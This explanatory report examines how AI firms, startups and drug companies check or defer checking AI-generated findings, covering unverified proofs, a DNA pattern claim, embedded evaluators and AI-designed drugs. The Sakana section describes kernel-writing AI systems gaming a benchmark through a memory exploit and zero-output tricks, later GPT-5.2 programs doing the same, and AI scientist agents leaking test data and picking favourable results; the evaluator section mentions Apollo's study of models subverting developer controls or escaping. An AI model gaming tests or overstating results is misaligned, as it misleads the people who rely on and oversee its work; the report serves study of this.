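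Human mathematicians make mistakes too. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics, and when the startup Axiom Math translated a huge human-written proof into Lean, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. In October, by contrast, many unverified results arrived together, and some relied on others. OpenAI's 62-page solution of one version of Hilbert's tenth problem (whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions) uses two new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed, and it holds only if both are correct.

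Mathematicians and computer scientists also complained about the writing. Gasarch found most of the papers hard to read, even for experts, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Fortnow had asked Claude to rewrite one of the most important papers, and Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. Leech and colleagues add that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Fortnow was more forgiving, because early versions of human proofs are often badly written too.

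Before the release, OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. The company promised better citations, clearer explanations and money for workshops on the major results. On 26 October it changed its procedure. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the refutation together with results in harmonic analysis and quantum physics, and described the manuscripts as "raw research data". For each result, the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", advising on its release and organising groups to understand the work.

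OpenAI therefore clearly deferred verification in the October 6 release, at least for the results without Lean proofs. It could claim priority for hundreds of results immediately and leave much of the checking to others. It admitted the uncertainty and withdrew the faulty papers quickly, which limited the damage. But a mathematician who spent a week studying a false proof lost more than OpenAI did.

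Competition did not force OpenAI to release unfinished work. When OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was working on related fluid problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and he announced results only hours before OpenAI did. Still, according to Computational Complexity, Buckmaster published three results that had Lean proofs and held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

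### Anthropic's DNA pattern

CRISPR, the gene-editing technology, began as an unexplained pattern of repeats that researchers noticed in bacterial DNA in 1987. Researchers showed in 2007 that the repeats help bacteria fight viruses, and turned the system into an editing tool in 2012.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory earlier in the year and that the laboratory had made its first discovery. According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test what the agents report. In this case, 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the pattern is in the genetic code of viruses.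 Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before and that it was "reminiscent" of the one that led to CRISPR.

Anyone can confirm that such a pattern exists by searching the same DNA databases. Finding out what it does takes laboratory experiments, and as far as the press coverage shows, Anthropic announced it before experiments had settled its function. The comparison with CRISPR drew attention to that possible function, the part of the claim with the least evidence.

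Some biologists were angry. One argued in a widely shared post, supported by the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The history of CRISPR supports the objection, since 20 years passed between the first sighting and the proof of its function. It also suggests that a bare pattern is worth reporting, because nobody could have explained the repeats if nobody had noticed them. MIT Technology Review also considers it valuable to narrow down the candidates, but says companies should be clearer about what counts as a discovery.

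Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen raised a second objection, that his team had already found this pattern. He had often discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic had learned of the pattern from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). If the Copenhagen team had not published the pattern, both sides could be right, because a literature search would not have found it.

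### Do firms check where checking is cheap?

One explanation is that AI companies verify findings before announcing them when verification is quick and wins them credit, but announce first when it is slow. The times fit this explanation well. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to translate it into Lean and check it, so verification added about a fifth to the time. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus, and had a Lean proof the next day. Biological experiments can take weeks or months, so waiting to learn what its pattern did might have made Anthropic's 21-hour project many times longer.

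The explanation also works within mathematics. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) shows that some true statements are very awkward to put into Lean. One proof about the power of randomised algorithms requires the claim that a computer can combine some strings of bits in a reasonable time. Fortnow had left this claim out of an earlier written version because it is so obvious, but proving it formally for an idealised computer is very complicated. OpenAI's October 6 release included a major result of this type, L = RL = BPL, without a Lean proof.

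But OpenAI then posted a Lean proof of that result by about mid-month. It could have waited a week or two for the check, but it chose to publish first. The cost of checking may explain which results came with Lean proofs, but not why OpenAI released the others so soon. One likely reason is the race with Anthropic. Another is that the company risked little by labelling a result as unverified and letting mathematicians look for mistakes.

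Lean proofs also bring AI companies credit, because an expert who could dismiss a company's 100-page argument as probably wrong has to take it seriously once a computer has verified every step. Biology has no comparable certificate for a company to cite in a press release, and the attention goes to whoever announces the pattern.

This comparison rests on only a few announcements. The most carefully checked came from OpenAI and the biological claim came from Anthropic, so the difference could reflect the firms' habits. Anthropic's work in mathematics counts against that explanation. In September it published a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and experts concluded that it was sound. However, mathematicians had accepted the theorem for decades, so the machine-checked proof was the whole achievement, and Anthropic had nothing to announce until it was finished.

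Anthropic may also have verified everything it strictly claimed. If the pattern exists and nobody had published it, the company exaggerated the finding by calling it a discovery and comparing it to CRISPR, but it did not skip a check. The DNA case is therefore weaker evidence of relaxed verification than the October 6 release, even though checking is slower in biology.

### Findings the companies use themselves

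AI companies also act on findings they never publish. If an agent reports that a change to the training method makes models learn faster, the company can adopt the change the same day, and no outsider will know whether anyone checked the finding.

People cannot review all AI-generated work line by line. Anthropic's agents wrote about 13 million lines of code in 11 days for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who read one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about nine working years to read it all. Nobody had to, because Lean checked the proof and experts could concentrate on whether it stated the right theorem. The code that trains a model has no such checker. Engineers can test it, but a test catches only the failures it covers. Agents can't fill the gap by reviewing their own code, because Lee and colleagues found that they judge their own work poorly.

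The incentives favour skipping checks here. In an invented example, checking a proposed training improvement costs a company $0.1 million plus a delay worth $0.5 million. The improvement has a 20% chance of being useless, in which case a company that skipped the check wastes $2 million of computing. Skipping therefore saves $0.6 million and loses $0.4 million on average, so the company gains by skipping even though it bears the entire loss. Strong competition makes time more valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Without such a law, a company that waited alone would give its rivals that time to gain on it.

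Secrecy also removes the main penalty for a false result, which is being publicly discredited. If OpenAI published a false proof, mathematicians would find the error and Retraction Watch would report it, but the company can quietly drop a false result from an internal experiment. Rivals don't hear about the failure, so it doesn't make them more careful.

There are good reasons to doubt that this is unchecked acceptance. When engineers adopt a faster training method and then measure how well the model learns, they are verifying the finding, often within hours. If the method does not work, the measurements will probably show it. The company also pays for wasted computing, so it has a strong reason to check expensive decisions. It would be foolish to start a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars based on one agent's unverified claim.

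This reassurance applies better to findings about performance than to findings that a new model is safe. A model can behave well in tests and badly later, so the company may not learn quickly that a safety finding was wrong. If the model causes harm, much of the loss falls on the public. Suppose an agent designs a safety test, runs it and reports that the model passed. The company gains weeks by accepting the report, and it may not discover a flaw in the test until after release. If AI companies start accepting findings unchecked, they are more likely to start with safety findings like this one than with faster training methods.

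### What outside evaluators may see

In September 2026 the leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organizations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as giving evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, warned that the promise might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

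The usual alternative is to test a model just before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses what happens while a company uses the model internally, often long before release. Apollo's worst cases include a model that escapes control inside the company or corrupts its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which an evaluator cannot learn from the finished model.

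Anthropic went first, reporting in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice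 of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them, but agreed that the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

Two of the pilots are relevant to the question of who checks internal findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of the company's alignment tests, which measure behaviour such as deception and cheating on tasks. Transluce will judge how well the tests measure what they are meant to. The review therefore checks the type of finding that a company has most reason to accept too easily, though six weeks is short and the tests will change with each new model.

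Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions cover the models' behavior, not how often OpenAI's staff accept a model's results without a separate check, although the evaluators may well get some idea of that while they are there. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers of Apollo's report should at least be able to tell what Apollo was not allowed to examine.

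## Startups: Sakana AI's mistaken speed-ups

OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts out of 722 without much harm to its business, but a startup may have only one result to show investors. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded by former Google researchers in 2023, is a well-documented example of a startup announcing an AI-generated finding too soon.

### The claim and the corrected figures

In February 2025 Sakana presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes programs for graphics chips using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. AI models spend much of their running time on a few basic operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers usually take the code for these operations from PyTorch, a free software library. Sakana claimed that its programs did the same work 10 to 100 times faster, Hackster reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer"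 Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Few engineers can write such fast programs by hand, so the system would have been valuable to any AI company.

X users tried the programs within days. One found that they made training three times slower, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, which Kowatek reposted. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. On 22 February, in the same week as the announcement, Sakana thanked the X user main_horse for discovering that its system had found a way to "cheat". Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces the statement. The company also apologised.

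It took longer to find out how fast the programs really were. According to a Nikkei Asia headline on Techmeme (*Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*), Ha's preliminary estimate was that they were 10% to 100% faster than PyTorch. Sakana published a revised paper in September. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when tasks with known flaws were left out. Some of the programs that exploited those flaws had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

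An outside check of the original programs found an even lower average speed-up of 1.13 times. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers took 59 tasks and had a language model review the fastest program for each in Sakana's public archive, moving to the next fastest if it rejected one. The average covers the 52 tasks for which the model found an acceptable program, after reviewing 450 programs in all. Some of the rejected programs worked, but only by calling PyTorch's own routines. The researchers used Sakana's timings and did not run the programs again.

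### How a program could pass without doing the work

Sakana tested its programs on KernelBench, a public collection of 250 tasks. The test gives PyTorch and the new program the same input, compares their answers and times both. Sakana's system wrote many programs, dropped the ones that failed, and used the rest as examples for the next round. This process favours any program that passes the test and runs fast, whether or not it does the calculation.

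Sakana blamed a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that in some cases let programs avoid the correctness check. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which built the benchmark, describes a common trick of this type. The new program does nothing, but the checker reads reused memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation, so it passes the program. The program also runs very fast because it does no work. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark compared this to a system marking its own homework.

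Other false speed-ups came from badly designed tasks. In one KernelBench task, the steps cancel out, so the correct answer is always zero, and a program that skips the calculation and writes zeros is marked correct. Many tasks also used only one size of input, although a useful program has to handle many. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats testing only one size as the central failure in the Sakana case, and proposes testing each program on sizes that its developer has not seen.

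Sakana had some warning, but only days before the announcement. According to Lange and colleagues, a METR report dated 14 February 2025 had identified problems with about 40 of the tasks.

Sakana tested its programs, but this was not full verification, because the system had used the same test to choose the programs. A high score might mean a fast program or one that exploited a loophole in the test. Somebody needed to run the winning programs on a different test, or at least read the most surprising ones.

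A simple calculation would also have raised doubts. *Improving Efficiency* estimates the shortest time in which a chip could physically complete each task, and treats any program more than 10% faster than this limit as suspicious. Across the 59 tasks, the limit averaged about 7.5 times PyTorch's speed. A single task might allow much more, but a claimed speed-up of 100 times should be checked. This method catches only extreme cases, since most of the programs that gamed the test in that study did not exceed the limit.

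### Why outsiders found the mistake so quickly

Sakana had published the programs, so anyone with a suitable graphics chip could run them. The people who tested them did so because they wanted faster software. Preparing a program takes about a minute, and timing it then shows whether it is slower than PyTorch. By contrast, a biologist who doubted what Anthropic's DNA pattern did would have needed weeks or months of experiments.

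Sakana's check was extremely easy to run, and the company still announced a false result, which complicates the idea that AI companies check their findings when checking is easy. OpenAI's Lean proofs were also easy to check, but it is harder for a program to get a missing step past Lean than to pass a badly written speed test. An easy check protects a company only if it rejects false results even when an AI system is searching for ways to pass it.

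### What the episode cost Sakana

The mistake embarrassed the company, but there is little evidence of lasting damage. DoNews' *SakanaAI* page lists a valuation of ¥180 billion in June 2024. In November 2025, nine months after the false announcement, Sakana raised money at a valuation of ¥400 billion. Yang Liang (2026), in *Sakana AI reportedly plans IPO as early as autumn 2027*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that the company has hired Goldman Sachs to advise on an initial public offering that could be one of the largest by a Japanese startup.

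Its research continued too. In March 2025, a month after the apology, Sakana announced that a workshop at the ICLR conference had accepted one of three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist-v2 system (EMEA Tribune, *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*). Kasirzadeh later tested that system and one other, and found that they let test data leak into training and picked out favourable results (*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, 2025). Sakana also claimed that a system it released as open source made its team's program ten times faster in a 2025 programming contest. More than 400 people came to its symposium in October 2026, where Robert Lange, the corrected paper's lead author, gave a talk (Sakana AI, 2026).

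This doesn't prove that the mistake did Sakana no harm. Investors were paying more for AI companies generally, and Sakana might have been worth even more without the mistake. They may also have cared mainly about Sakana's other work, or given it credit for admitting the problem within days. But another startup would see that Sakana had a week of bad publicity and then a valuation more than twice as high.

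Sakana AI has not kept the episode very visible. The web address of the original announcement now shows the company's abstract of the revised paper, which discusses loopholes in benchmarks but does not mention the February claims.

### Why a startup might announce first

Suppose a startup has a result with an 80% chance of being true, and needs new investment within six months to survive. If it announces now and the result holds up, it has a 50% chance of raising the money. If it spends three months checking first, a rival may announce something similar, and that chance falls to 40%. The startup therefore has a 40% chance of survival if it announces now (0.8 × 0.5) and a 32% chance if it checks first (0.8 × 0.4).

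In these invented figures, investors always discover a false result in time and refuse to invest. The startup still does better by announcing without checking, because a false result leaves it without investment whether it finds the error itself or somebody else does, though a public error also brings some embarrassment. An established firm, however, can quietly drop a failed project and carry on, whereas a public failure could hurt its other products. Shavell's argument about actors with few assets therefore applies to reputation as well as money.

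Investors can unintentionally strengthen this incentive. They can read about a claimed 100-fold speed-up in a headline, but they would need an engineer to judge the test behind it. A carefully measured 49% improvement would be useful to many companies, but it would excite investors much less.

Sakana does not fit this explanation especially well. It had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars, so it probably wasn't about to run out of money, and a proper check would have taken only days. It seems more likely that its researchers trusted a bad test. The case is therefore weaker evidence about desperate startups, but it shows that a company can also relax verification by relying on an automatic check without noticing that it no longer works.

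### Theranos: when customers could not run the test

Theranos, a Californian startup that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. It began selling tests to patients in pharmacies in 2013, and investors valued it at about $9 billion. The machines did not work as claimed, but Theranos kept them secret, so neither patients nor investors could try them on samples with known results. A patient with a strange reading could go to another laboratory, but one disagreement might be chance. The public learned of the problems only in October 2015, when John Carreyrou reported them in the Wall Street Journal with the help of former employees. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022. Nobody has shown that Sakana deceived anyone deliberately, as Theranos did. But Theranos's false claims also lasted for years because outsiders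 could not test them, whereas outsiders could test Sakana's and exposed it within days.

### Kosmos: a startup that published its error rate

Edison Scientific, a commercial offshoot of the non-profit FutureHouse, took a more open approach in November 2025 when it launched Kosmos, an AI system that analyses scientific data. Given a dataset and a question, Kosmos works for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers, runs about 42,000 lines of code and writes up three or four discoveries. In the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) priced a run at $200 and said that 79.4% of the system's conclusions were accurate.

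That figure comes from the accompanying technical paper, *Kosmos*, by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025). They took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts had to repeat the analysis or look for support in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. They could at first answer "unsure". If a statement was unclear, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it and asked again.

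The results depended heavily on the type of statement (the counts follow from the published percentages):

- Data analysis: 85.5% accurate, or 47 of 55 statements.
- Claims about the literature: 82.1%, or 23 of 28.
- Interpretation that combined the two: 57.9%, or 11 of 19.

This is a fairly good test because the experts worked independently, so a plausible explanation from Kosmos could not sway them. But it included only 19 interpretive statements, so the true accuracy on that type could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The company also chose the three reports.

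The low score for interpretation matters most, since new discoveries would usually appear in the interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as if they were scientifically important, and the evaluators found that it often overstated its claims.

An outside audit found a similar mixture. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They compared each with what randomly chosen genes would show in the same data:

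- One hypothesis named two genes whose activity was supposed to predict how breast cancer cells respond. The first did no better than many random genes. The second, CDO1, did better than 99.6% of them.
- A set of 12 genes predicted the return of prostate cancer better than about 98% of random sets, but the size of its effect was unremarkable. Nusrat and Nusrat called this result uncertain.
- The third hypothesis, that cells better equipped to repair DNA would react more strongly to radiation, was false on their analysis. The correlation ran slightly the other way, and about three quarters of random gene sets produced one at least as strong. The data covered only four cell lines.

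Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate. Nusrat and Nusrat also used the same datasets as Kosmos, so even the CDO1 hypothesis still needs a test on new data.

### Who is left to find the errors

Each Kosmos discovery contains about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them are wrong, and the customer does not know which ones. Kosmos makes the errors easier to find by linking every claim to the code or paper behind it. But Mitchener and colleagues say no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important, so a scientist has to do it.

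Checking the report takes much longer than ordering it. Each discovery rests on eight or nine separate pieces of work by Kosmos's agents. Edison estimates that a scientist needs about two hours for one data analysis. If all the pieces were data analyses, repeating them for three or four discoveries would take roughly 50 to 70 hours. A laboratory that buys a run for $200 could therefore need one or two weeks to check the results.

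Edison was unusually honest about Kosmos's limits. It warned in its announcement that Kosmos often "goes down rabbit holes", and said it was still testing some of the seven featured discoveries in the laboratory. It openly deferred some checks on its own discoveries, and it lets customers decide how much to check theirs. The headline claim that a run does six months of a scientist's work makes it tempting for customers to check little. That figure is the average estimate of seven scientists who had tried Kosmos, and it does not subtract the time needed to check the output.

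### More recent evidence

Some startups have good commercial reasons to verify their results. Wafer, which also uses AI to write programs for graphics chips, has customers who can time the programs themselves, so they would soon discover a false speed-up. Wafer has publicly described false results that it caught itself. One program read past the end of its allotted memory, so its answer depended on whatever data was there. Wafer now runs each program repeatedly on the same input and rejects it if the answers differ at all. Edison Scientific continues to publish tests of AI systems on scientific tasks, and its *Edison Advances* shows one that it updated in October 2026.

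Models still write programs that game speed tests. In *Improving Efficiency*, programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appeared to be 5.34 times faster than PyTorch in one setup. After the researchers removed those that gamed the test or only called PyTorch's routines, the average was 2.85. Telling a smaller model not to game the test made no consistent difference, and in one setup the number of offending attempts rose from 50 to 95. The researchers removed the offending programs before reporting their main results, a step that Sakana missed.

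These cases cannot show that startups are more likely than other companies to relax verification. OpenAI, which is far richer than Sakana, released hundreds of mathematical results before anyone had fully checked them. Startups also face different constraints. Drug startups need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug, and startups that want to edit embryos face legal bans in many countries, while a software startup can publish whatever it likes. A fair comparison would need error rates from many startups and established firms making similar claims, and nobody seems to have collected them.

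The known cases are also a biased sample. Sakana's mistake became public because the company published its programs. If it had kept them private and sold only the results, outsiders might never have noticed. The startups with the worst habits may therefore be missing from the record.

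## Established drug companies and their regulators: medicines designed with AI

A company that finds a promising medicine with AI has to test it on people for years and then get a regulator's approval before selling it, whereas Sakana could release its programs as soon as it had written them. Drug companies therefore have less freedom to relax verification than AI companies or university laboratories do, and how much they have depends largely on whether regulators keep their current requirements.

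### How a medicine reaches patients

Researchers first test a candidate on cells and animals, mainly to find out whether it is safe enough to give to people. In the United States, the company then sends an investigational new drug application (IND) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and can start human trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the FDA's outline of the trials:

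- Phase 1: 20 to 100 people take the drug, and researchers look for dangerous effects and a suitable dose. About 70% of drugs go on to the next phase.
- Phase 2: up to several hundred patients take it, which gives the first evidence of whether it works. About 33% go on.
- Phase 3: 300 to 3,000 patients take part, and researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Between 25% and 30% go on.

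On these figures, about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. Industry estimates of the phase 3 success rate tend to be higher, at more than half. After a drug gets through phase 3, the company submits its results to the FDA, which decides whether to allow the drug on the market.

AI is used mostly before clinical trials start. It can propose a target (the molecule in the body that the drug should act on), design a compound to act on that target, or predict how the compound will behave. A chemist can test in the laboratory whether a compound binds to its target, but usually only a trial in patients can show whether acting on that target helps them.

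A company can therefore accept an AI system's choice of molecule with little checking. This is deferred verification, and the company cannot skip the later check because the law forbids sale before approval. A bad choice mostly wastes the company's own money, so it has good reason to run the cheap laboratory tests anyway. The main risk to others is to trial volunteers, who are the first people to take the drug.

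Trials can't correct every mistake, though. When a model ranks thousands of compounds, chemists make and test the most promising ones and ignore the rest. If the best medicine is near the bottom of the list, it goes undiscovered. Companies already accept these low rankings unchecked. A wrong one can deprive them and their future patients of a useful medicine, but it doesn't expose anyone to a harmful drug.

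### Zasocitinib, from Nimbus to Takeda

The AI-linked drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. The drug blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. The startup Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began the work around 2016, according to IntuitionLabs.

TYK2 has three close relatives, and a drug that blocks those too can cause side effects. According to Schrödinger's account on Extrapolations, the team had to model how each candidate would bind to all four proteins. The team relied on free energy perturbation, a physics calculation that estimates how much more tightly one compound binds than another. Nimbus combined simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified zasocitinib in 2020. In an interview for Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven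 Chemistry*, a member of the development team said the drug bound to TYK2 very strongly in laboratory tests, as its designers had predicted.

Takeda, a large Japanese drug company, bought zasocitinib from Nimbus in December 2022 for $4 billion in guaranteed cash. BioPharma Dive reports that Nimbus had announced success in a phase 2 trial, which set off a bidding war. The bidders were paying for evidence from patients, since the computer predictions had existed for at least two years by then.

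Takeda then ran two main phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya, 2026, in *Q&A*). After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, reports serious adverse event rates of 3% on zasocitinib, 1.5% on apremilast, an older pill, and under 1% on placebo. Takeda said it saw no notable new safety problems. A phase 1 trial could not have shown a difference this small, because among 50 people it would amount to one or two cases.

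In a third trial, Takeda compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, the TYK2 drug that Bristol Myers Squibb already sells as Sotyktu. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib (Campbell, 2026, in *EADV 2026*). A company does not normally have to beat a competitor's drug to get approval, so Takeda probably ran this trial to persuade doctors and insurers, who would otherwise have little reason to switch. Competition, which led structural biologists to check less, gave Takeda a reason to check more because its customers want evidence.

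The FDA is now giving zasocitinib a priority review, which shortens the agency's deliberation but doesn't change the evidence it requires. The agency should decide in the first quarter of 2027, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the date in mid-March. European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

### Did AI design it?

Graham Heap, a Takeda vice president, told Dermatology Times that AI lets researchers design and screen far more compounds and find one that fits its target well. But Nimbus's president of research and development, Peter Tummino, would not call a compound from 2020 the first AI-approved drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Scientists already knew that TYK2 was a good target, and much of the design came from physics calculations. In LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), Nimbus says it adopted physics-based design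 before machine learning and AI assistants.

Tummino's description seems more accurate. FDA approval of zasocitinib would be poor evidence that AI findings are reliable, partly because AI did only some of the work and partly because Takeda tested the drug on nearly 3,000 patients. Some people will still call it proof if the drug is approved.

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, has a much better claim to the label. Insilico used generative AI to find both the target and the molecule. But Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* points out that Insilico's press release credits AI with the drug's chemical structure, while its two patents on the drug name only human inventors. In 2022 a US court ruled that only people can be inventors, so a company may want to emphasise AI when it addresses investors and the work of its scientists when it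 applies for patents.

### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its tracker, on 18 November 2026. Several are in phase 3 trials.

Rentosertib did well in a small phase 2 trial of 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, which will follow about 320 people in China for a year. The main results should arrive around October 2029. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma. It plans two phase 3 trials of 786 people each and expects results in late 2028 or early 2029.

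Other candidates have already failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug never got beyond an early trial. It also reports that AI-discovered drugs have so far succeeded more often than others in phase 1, but that this advantage may not last into later trials. One plausible reason is that AI is better at designing a safe, predictable molecule than at working out what causes a disease.

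If a regulator had let Insilico sell rentosertib after phase 2, patients with a deadly disease would have had it three or four years earlier, which is a serious argument for skipping phase 3. But on the FDA's figures, at least seven in ten drugs that reach phase 3 go no further, and even on the industry's figures around four in ten don't. Not all of those drugs are useless or harmful, since some companies stop for commercial reasons. Still, the chance that a drug will disappoint at this stage is far higher than GPT-6 Astra's 2% error rate on well-posed physics problems, and there is no good evidence yet that AI has lowered that chance much.

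### What a large company gains and risks

Delays are expensive for drug companies. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, and trials use up many of them. US law gives some of the time back, but a long delay still costs sales at the end of the patent, when a successful drug often earns the most. Some analysts expect zasocitinib to reach $5 billion a year in sales if regulators also approve it for other diseases. At that level, three months of sales would bring in $1.25 billion. Takeda also needs new products soon because later this decade it will lose patent protection on Entyvio, a bowel-disease drug that earns it more than $6 billion a year.

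A large company, however, can lose a lot from a bad drug. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims. Merck could afford the settlement and stay in business. A small startup would have gone bankrupt and left most of the claims unpaid, so by Shavell's argument it has less reason to check its drugs.

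A large company, unlike a startup with a single drug, also has to deal with the same regulator again. Takeda hopes to launch at least three other new drugs in the next few years. If it misled the FDA about zasocitinib, the agency's reviewers would probably be much more suspicious of its applications for those drugs.

Some of this pressure reaches startups through the companies that buy their drugs. Large companies usually run the late trials and the approval process, so a startup like Nimbus has to convince an experienced buyer. A buyer with $4 billion at stake wants to see results in patients, even if the startup's founder would be happy with an AI prediction.

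### Lobbying for lower requirements

A company that cannot legally skip a trial can still ask regulators to stop requiring it. Such a change would relax verification for every company at once, so none would have to relax its standards alone. In *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi predict that companies with AI-designed drugs will push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for no traditional trial of whether the drug works.

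This is a prediction, and Epstein and Niazi name no company that has done so. Some past behavior also points the other way. In 2020, several vaccine makers publicly pledged not to seek approval before they had phase 3 results. Large companies also have a selfish reason to keep trials demanding. Nimbus sold zasocitinib to a company that could run trials on thousands of people. If approval required only a small trial, a startup could more easily keep its drug and compete. A large company might therefore prefer faster reviews and longer patents to lower standards of evidence.

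Individual incumbents could still ask for exemptions for their own types of drug, arguing that AI models predict those types particularly well, and some of those requests would be reasonable. Niazi has argued that biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological medicines, often don't need a new trial to show that they work, because laboratory instruments can compare the copy with the original in great detail. Epstein and Niazi contrast biosimilars with a drug for Alzheimer's disease that acts on a target nobody has tested in humans, where even a model's most confident prediction could not replace a trial.

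They propose that the FDA should state what uncertainty each required study is meant to resolve, and accept a model or a smaller study instead if either can resolve it. They would also have companies test their models against real outcomes in patients, since agreement between two models proves little. The rule is sensible, but it gives lobbyists something to argue about in every case, and the company usually knows its own model better than the regulator does.

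### How the FDA treats evidence from AI

The FDA does not accept a model's prediction as proof that a drug works. Epstein and Niazi describe its emerging approach as testing whether a model is credible for the decision it supports. A model that helps to choose a starting dose, for instance, needs less supporting evidence than one that would replace a trial. In June 2026 the agency updated its guidance on using computer models to select doses, according to Fierce Biotech.

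The FDA is also planning a pilot on AI in early trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics have asked the agency to explain the pilot's purpose and set specific measures of success. Without such measures, it would be hard to tell whether AI had improved the trials or only made them quicker.

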